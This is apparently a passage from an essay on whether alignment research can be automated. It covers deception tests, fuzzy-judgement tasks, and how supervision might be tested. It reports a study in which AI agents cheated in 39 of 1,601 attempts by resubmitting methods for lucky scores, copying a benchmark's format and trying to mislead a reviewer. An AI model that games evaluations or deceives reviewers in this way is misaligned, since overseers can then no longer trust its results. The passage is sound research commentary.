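The study does weaken the case for a broader pessimism about judgement-laden tasks. Once people had built several tests for deception, agents could search for ways to reduce it much as they would search for a faster algorithm, even though reducing deception seems to require judgement. Premise 3's claim that developers can make tasks checkable holds for this part of the work. People still have to decide which failures to test for and whether a model that passes is honest in situations the tests don't cover. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a problem for future work, since an agent has nothing to improve against without a test.

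Through monitoring, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### How much alignment research depends on judgement

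In January, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve. He still thinks automated alignment research may not depend on solving them. Many areas already have a measure of progress, and in others researchers could write a rubric, let agents optimise against it and fix it until it is hard to exploit. Agents that lack good taste in research problems could try many ideas, and people could filter the findings and have the agents replicate the most interesting ones.

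Leike adds that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need an AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read, and it can take on the harder problem. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly regards much alignment research as ordinary empirical science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks automating it could help a great deal with the conceptual part, which is harder to evaluate.

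Both arguments are strongest while people can follow the work. Leike himself warns that once models act in ways people don't understand, improving them will feel like optimising against a test that researchers can't inspect or fully trust. He also observes that decisions of taste take up only a small part of his team's time, but this is weaker support than it seems. A judgement that takes an hour can invalidate a year of measurements, as with the ten papers that share one assumption.

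A commenter on Leike's post objects that fuzzy judgement isn't a separate stage that people can check. An agent that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report, and copies of the same model may make the same poor choices everywhere. The commenter adds that human writing currently connects checkable work to good judgement, as when mathematicians explain their proofs in prose. As models move beyond what people have done, they will have less such writing to learn from, and the commenter predicts that preference data will shape more of their judgement. If so, preference coverage and judge error will matter more as models improve, even if verifiers also improve.

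Researchers could test part of this now. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that specialists can judge reliably and other people can't. Non-specialists would supervise an AI system, with or without help such as debate, and specialists would then grade its work. If fresh comparisons by non-specialists were enough, the specialists' grades would keep rising. If judge error were the main obstacle, the specialists' grades would stop rising while the non-specialists' ratings continued to rise.
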